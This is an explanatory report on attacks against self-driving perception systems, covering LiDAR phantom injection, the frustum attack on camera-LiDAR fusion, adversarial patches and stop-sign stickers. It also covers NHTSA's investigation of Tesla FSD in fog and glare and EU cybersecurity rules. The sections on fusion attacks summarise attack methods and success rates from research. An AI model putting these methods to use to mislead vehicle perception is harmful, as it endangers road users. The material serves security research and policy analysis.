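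Two defences helped somewhat. Smoothing the sensor data reduced the attack's success rate to 66% without making the ordinary cone harder to detect, and retraining the camera network on altered objects reduced it to 69% in a test with the bench. An attacker who knows about the smoothing could probably design around it. Adding radar might make the attack harder, but an object's shape also affects its radar echo.

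### False points in line with a real car

An attacker may not need to fool both sensors. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) first simulated ordinary LiDAR injection, which creates a phantom object while ignoring the camera image. Fusion gave real protection against this simple attack, and three of the four fusion networks generally accepted the phantoms in less than 5% of cases. The fourth, EPNet, did worse, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

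The frustum attack exploits the fact that a camera cannot measure distance. A box around a car in the image corresponds to a pyramid-shaped region of space, called a frustum, that extends away from the camera. False LiDAR points anywhere in this region fall inside the box in the image, so they appear consistent with the camera data. In one example, a fusion network relied on 20 false points instead of the 238 real points on a car 25 m away and reported the car at the wrong distance.

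Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million attacks on three LiDAR networks and four fusion networks. Nearly every real car between 15 and 40 m away could serve as cover for a phantom. However, they counted a car as vulnerable if any of the many attacks they tried on it worked. An attacker on the road would have to choose one attack without knowing whether it would work, so this result overstates the likely success rate.

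One defence checks for the gap that a real object leaves in the point cloud. It missed between 92% and 100% of the successful attacks, depending on the network, because few beams appeared to pass through the phantoms.

The attack could also affect a tracker. In a simulated junction scene, the tracker accepted eight of ten false detections within two seconds and predicted a collision about a second later. In another scene, the attack made the car ahead seem to pull away, which could cause adaptive cruise control to speed up. In a third test, the researchers edited recorded sensor data and replayed the resulting commands in a simulator, and Apollo braked sharply for a phantom object.

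They also injected points with a real laser, but both the laser and the target LiDAR, a VLP-16 without random timing, were stationary. On newer sensors, the false points would stay in line with the real car but spread out much more than in these simulations, so the effect on them remains unclear. Lasers that remove points may also threaten fusion, and *You Can't See Me* examined their effect on three fusion models.

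### A patch that outweighs correct LiDAR data

Cheng, Choi and colleagues attacked six networks that use early or middle fusion by altering only the camera images and leaving the LiDAR data correct. They tested the attack on 375 frames from nuScenes.

A program first searched for the parts of the image where a change would do the most damage. In four networks, these were mainly the pedestrians and vehicles. In two versions of the BEVFusion network, the road and walls were sensitive too. Both versions convert the camera features into a view from above before merging them with the LiDAR features, which may help a disturbance spread to nearby objects.

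A patch on the road had almost no effect on the first four networks. It reduced the average precision of the two BEVFusion versions from 82.4 to 35.3 and from 88.6 to 55.3. Their scores for pedestrians fell from about 99 to 24 and 34. The team designed this patch for a car standing still, for example at a junction, so the result may not apply to a moving car.

A patch on the object worked against all six. The average confidence in that object fell from 0.728 to 0.156, while detection of other objects hardly changed. In a network that used only cameras, confidence fell from 0.955 to 0.095. The LiDAR data therefore limited the relative loss to 79% instead of 90%, which is little protection given that the object's LiDAR points were intact.

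A late-fusion car that accepts a detection from either sensor might have done better, because its LiDAR detector would still have reported the object separately. Middle fusion usually scores higher on benchmarks, but it produces only one list of detections, which a disturbance from one sensor can affect.

For a physical test, Cheng and colleagues photographed people and a printed patch on a closed road. They replaced the camera images in 30 recorded frames with these photographs, matching the pedestrians' positions. The average confidence fell from 0.672 without the patch to 0.217 with it. The LiDAR data still came from the original street, so the two sensors did not record the same scene, and no car drove past the patch.

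### Which errors reach the brakes

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on attacks on vehicle sensors and their defences. For each attack, they drew a graph with arrows from one error to the next and a condition on each arrow. Two experts drew each graph separately and then resolved their differences. The graphs therefore show the experts' judgement and don't measure how often each error spreads.

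A removal attack causes a collision only if the hidden object is close to the moving car and the detector misses it in almost every frame. The fused result must also depend mainly on the attacked sensor. Unnecessary braking is easier to cause, because a false object near the car can be enough even if it is missing from some frames.

Many errors never reach the planner. If the attack erases an object from the LiDAR data, the camera may still detect it. If both miss it briefly, the tracker can keep estimating its position. Apollo also smooths the paths of tracked objects and may not predict any movement for one that is barely moving. A published attack that tries to make a parked car appear to start moving might therefore fail on Apollo, although it works on a prediction network tested alone.

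The same software can make other errors worse. A tracker can turn a phantom that appears in only some frames into a continuous object. Prediction can then extend the phantom's path into the car's lane, so the planner brakes while it is still some distance away. This could help attackers, because a convincing phantom is hardest to create at close range, where a real object would have many LiDAR points.

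The review covers 59 attacks on object detection or positioning, and researchers had tested only four of them against sensor fusion. The success rates of the other 55 are weak evidence of how well those attacks would work on a car that combines its sensors.

### Recent tests of fusion

Zhang, Luo and colleagues also ran three small experiments on nuScenes data, combining BEVFusion with tracking and prediction software. When they delayed the LiDAR data by one second, the network misplaced some objects and missed a vehicle only 10 m ahead. The car moves during that second, so the old point cloud no longer matches the new image. Software could reject such old data if the time stamps are reliable.

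The second experiment switched the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and discarded the car's history, which left the prediction software with too little data to forecast the vehicle's path. The position of the box was correct throughout.

In the third experiment, they shifted the car's estimate of its own position by less than a metre. This made all the other vehicles appear displaced, and the prediction software wrongly forecast that one of them would accelerate towards the car. The researchers inserted all three errors directly into the data, using a single scene for each. The experiments therefore show which errors can disrupt fusion, tracking and prediction, but not how easily an attacker could cause them.

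The 2026 tests give little reason to think newer fusion networks have solved the problem. In the ATLAS benchmark, camera images did not clearly protect the fusion detector, and tampering with the camera alone disrupted the camera-radar methods. Neither result shows how a complete car would respond.

### Why fusion helps least with signs

LiDAR can show whether a sign is a solid object, so it could expose a stop sign projected onto a wall, because it would measure only the wall. But it can't show what is printed on a physical sign. A stop sign returns practically the same points with or without stickers, and a fake sign printed on a board looks just as solid as a real one.

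Even a stop sign's octagonal shape is of limited use to LiDAR. With the beam spacing of the roof LiDAR in Waymo's research data, a sign 0.75 m wide would receive only about 15 points at 50 m, too few to reliably tell an octagon from a circle.

If stickers make the camera software read a stop sign as "45", the rules for combining detections have no LiDAR reading to compare with it, so the car needs another check, such as a map. A second camera could help if glare or dirt affects only one lens, but both cameras would record the same stickers.

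## Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

A second camera can make up for glare or dirt on one lens, but fog obscures every camera's view at once. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, relies on cameras alone. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to take over when the cameras fail. A driver who hasn't noticed the problem depends on the car for a warning.

### Nine crashes under investigation

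The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD in October 2024 after four crash reports. In the most serious crash, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), gives the number of vehicles as 3,203,754, up from about 2.4 million in the first stage. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* says an upgrade means the regulator has found enough to suggest a real and significant safety problem. It does not mean that NHTSA has established a defect.

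The alleged defect in Tesla's FSD concerns what NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, software that should recognise when the cameras can't see well. NHTSA is asking whether this software detects the problem and warns the driver early enough to react.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

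The official count is nine crashes, with one person killed and one injured, and NHTSA is analysing six more incidents. The true number may be higher, because Tesla said gaps in its data kept it from identifying all such crashes consistently. Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles also don't give a crash rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how far these cars drove with FSD engaged or how much of that driving was in fog.

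Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

### How software can notice that a camera sees badly

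Fog reduces the contrast between an object and its background. The contrast that reaches the camera is roughly:

C = C₀ × e^(−α × d)

C₀ is the contrast close up, d the distance and α the density of the fog. With an α of 0.03 per metre, a car 50 m away keeps 22% of its contrast, and one 100 m away keeps 5%. Fog also scatters light into the lens, so the image can still be bright, and software that checks only brightness would miss the loss of contrast. Low sun instead drives some pixels to their maximum value.

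Software can look for these signs directly, or a neural network can learn them from images labelled as foggy, dusty or full of glare. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA names two Tesla programs of this kind, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and asks for the size of their training data, their thresholds and the number of correct and false alarms.

It is difficult to set a threshold that catches poor visibility without raising too many false alarms. Suppose that visibility is poor in 10 out of 1,000 hours of driving, and that the software recognises 95% of the poor hours but raises a false alarm in 2% of the clear ones. It gives about 10 correct warnings and 20 false ones. Drivers soon learn to ignore a warning that is wrong two times out of three, so a manufacturer has a reason to make warnings rarer or less intrusive.

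In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why, and whether Tesla studied how this affected drivers' ability to recognise that they need to intervene. It has also asked whether changes meant to prevent needless braking made the software miss more cases of poor visibility.

The warning also has to come early. If a driver who has been letting FSD drive needs 2.5 seconds to react, a car at 100 km/h travels 69 m before the driver brakes and another 55 m during a hard stop, or about 125 m in all. If fog prevents the cameras from detecting a stationary car until it is 60 m away, a warning triggered by that detection comes 65 m too late.

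The software therefore has to react to the fog itself, before it detects an obstacle. It could also slow the car. At 59 km/h, the same driver could stop within 60 m.

NHTSA's request requires Tesla to state how long the software takes to recognise poor visibility after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long the driver has before the system switches off. Tesla must also list any conditions the software cannot recognise and give the software's maximum detection distances in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare.

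On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla claimed a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" that eliminates the loss of performance in glare, according to NHTSA's closing summary of the preliminary evaluation (2026). The name suggests that the network receives the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed image. That could preserve detail that image processing would discard, but it could not recover detail from pixels already at their maximum value or restore the contrast that fog removes. NHTSA has asked for the test results.

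### "Radar Saves Us"

NHTSA's information request, dated 2 July 2026, has 24 parts. In the fourth, the agency asks for emails, meeting notes and test records related to "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla submitted during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

The document is not public. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技, in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), suggests that Tesla may have long known that removing radar was risky. That is possible, but the document's title alone is weak evidence. The document could describe a few cases where radar helped, or an argument that Tesla's engineers considered and rejected.

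Another part of the request lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk. In one, Musk replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Tesla has to state whether each claim is accurate and whether it implies more automation than the system provides. This matters to the investigation because a driver who believes such a claim has less reason to watch the road in fog.

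Tesla originally had until 12 August to answer or face fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the answers, including those about "Radar Saves Us", photon-counting and the details of each crash. The answers about detection distances, thresholds and the yellow alert were still due in August.

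Both deadlines have passed, and Tesla's answers are not publicly known and may remain so. Tesla requested confidentiality for the whole of an earlier response, so that response has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

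While the investigation was still running, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described a crash in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026. A Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway at night and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility contributed to the crash. If the driver's account is correct, a silent yellow message would not have alerted him.

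### Fog is not an attacker

Natural conditions caused the nine cars' loss of visibility, and NHTSA's documents do not describe an attack on any of them. Natural conditions differ from attacks in ways that matter for defence.

Unlike fog, an attacker can choose a dangerous junction and calculate a new pattern after Tesla improves its software.

Fog and dust also affect several cameras at once, for the same reason. If three forward-facing cameras each failed 1% of the time, independently, all three would fail together one time in a million. If fog caused all of these failures, the three would fail together one time in a hundred, and adding a fourth camera would hardly help. A printed sticker can also make several cameras fail together.

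Manufacturers can measure failures caused by glare, fog and dust more easily than those caused by attacks. A company with millions of cars on the road can count hours of fog, alerts and crashes, and compare software versions. Sticker attacks on ordinary drivers leave no comparable record, so researchers have to estimate the danger from experiments.

Better detection of poor visibility would do little against most attacks on cameras. A stop sign covered in stickers produces a sharp, well-exposed image, so software that checks for bad images would not raise an alarm. The software is more likely to detect an attacker dazzling the camera, because the effect resembles low sun. But triggering the alarm may be enough for the attacker if it makes the car hand control to a driver who isn't ready.

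EA26002 is still useful evidence about attacks, because most attack studies test only the neural network or a simulated car. In these crashes, production cars failed to detect what was ahead, and nothing later in the driving system prevented the collision. An attack that caused the same failure could have the same outcome. The investigation does not address whether an attacker could cause that failure or how well FSD resists adversarial patches.

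### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla once used radar as well, but in May 2021 it announced that it was removing the forward radar from the Model 3 and Model Y. Tesla argues that cameras and neural networks are enough, much as human drivers rely on their eyes, and that extra sensors can make a car less safe. When two sensors disagree, the software has to select which one to use, and it may select the wrong one.

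Disagreements between sensors are hard to resolve, but they are also useful information. If radar indicates a vehicle 50 m ahead and the camera shows nothing, the car has a good reason to slow down, even before it has determined which sensor is right. A camera-only car avoids such disagreements but loses that information, so it has to judge from the camera images alone whether they can be trusted. According to NHTSA's preliminary findings, Tesla's software failed to do this.

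Tesla's staff may have disagreed about the decision, though the evidence is second-hand. 快科技, citing the news site Electrek, reports that engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and that Musk overruled them. He later acknowledged in a private message that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no satisfactory radar existed.

Tesla's main public evidence is its crash record. EVwire reports company figures covering 70,000 European users and 102 million km, in which cars using FSD had 4.1 times fewer collisions than manually driven ones. According to laSexta's *Tesla tendrá que esperar*, the manually driven cars were also Teslas, which at least removes differences between makes.

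It does not remove differences between roads. Assume that FSD is exactly as safe as manual driving, with 0.2 collisions per million km on motorways and 1.5 in towns. If drivers use FSD mainly on motorways, for 90% of its distance, and motorways make up only 30% of manual driving, the averages are:

FSD: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.33
Manual: 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.11

FSD would appear more than three times as safe even if it prevented no collisions. These numbers are invented, and the real mix of roads may be quite different, but a comparison has to correct for that mix. The figures also measure FSD together with a supervising driver, so they reflect the driver's corrections as well as the system's own driving.

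Waymo argues that camera-only systems improve quickly at first but stall at the last small gains in reliability. Suppose a camera-only system drives perfectly except on the 0.1% of its distance where fog effectively blinds the cameras. More training on clear roads would not help in the fog, because the images lack the detail the system needs. Over 102 million km, the system would drive 102,000 km blind, too little to show up clearly in an average crash rate.

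In support, Waymo can point to more than 170 million miles without a human driver, and to the dust storm in Phoenix in which LiDAR still identified a pedestrian. The mileage is impressive, and no supervising driver improved the record by intervening. But Waymo's cars also have radar and detailed maps, and they operate in selected areas, so their record shows that the whole system works without showing that it would fail without LiDAR. A direct test would run the same car through the same fog with the sensors other than its cameras switched on and then off, and neither company's figures come from such a test.

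For driverless cars, the evidence so far favors Waymo's argument over Tesla's. Human eyes also fail in fog, but a careful driver notices and slows down, so Tesla's comparison with human drivers holds only if its software also detects poor visibility and slows the car.

### What cybersecurity rules cover

NHTSA investigates cars that are already on the road. In the European Union, a manufacturer needs approval before it can sell a new type of car, and since July 2022 that approval has required compliance with United Nations Regulation No. 155 on vehicle cybersecurity. The manufacturer must show that it has a system for identifying, reducing and monitoring cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life.

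An annex to the regulation lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, such as hacked servers and manipulated software updates. The list includes tampering with the information a sensor collects, but the example given is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. The annex does not mention adversarial examples, and the regulation sets no test of whether a neural network can read an altered sign.

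Whether the regulation covers such attacks is therefore a matter of interpretation. It defines cybersecurity as protection against cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sticker on a public sign doesn't touch the car's electronics. But manufacturers must also assess "any other relevant risk", and almost a decade of published attacks makes this one hard to dismiss. An approval authority could demand to see the assessment, but it has no set standard for passing or failing it. The regulation doesn't cover fog, because fog involves no attacker.

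In *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (2021), the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the Joint Research Centre warned that paint on a road could mislead a car's navigation and stickers could stop it from recognising a stop sign. They recommended regular security assessments of the AI components throughout their life, though this doesn't bind manufacturers. Each software update can introduce a network with new weaknesses, which a one-off approval wouldn't cover.

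A New Jersey bill instead deals with the types of sensor on a car, which an inspector can easily check. But the fusion experiments showed that a network can miss a pedestrian even when its LiDAR data are intact, and LiDAR can't read an altered sign. A limit on the time between when fog sets in and when the warning appears would be harder to test, but it would directly address the failure in EA26002.

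### The European vote that did not happen

Tesla also needs approval for FSD in Europe, where it now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving. Individual countries can allow it provisionally, and seven had done so by late September 2026, according to laSexta. The Netherlands has asked for EU-wide approval, which requires a vote by member states in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles.

Tesla's supporters had hoped for that vote on 6 October, but it did not take place. The agenda allowed only 25 minutes for further discussion, as Loupia (2026) reported beforehand in *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne*. Germany's transport minister then backed rapid approval, according to Stan (2026) in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*.

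The next meeting was also postponed, to 15 December (Reuters, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*, 2026). On 1 December, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) wrote in its *Q&A* (2026) that a vote at that meeting was possible.

Much of the dispute concerns speed rather than fog. *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software* (Vimal, 2026) reports that Sweden's transport authority urged the committee to reject FSD unless Tesla removed the software's ability to exceed speed limits. Tesla replied that 98% of FSD driving is at or below the median speed of traffic, but this does not address the objection, because the traffic may be speeding too.

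In November, the Dutch vehicle authority approved a change that lowers how far Tesla's FSD may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Where the limit is 50 km/h, the maximum speed falls from 75 to 55 km/h, and the distance needed for a hard stop falls from 31 to 17 m. But if the car reads the 50 as an 80, the 10% margin allows 88 km/h.
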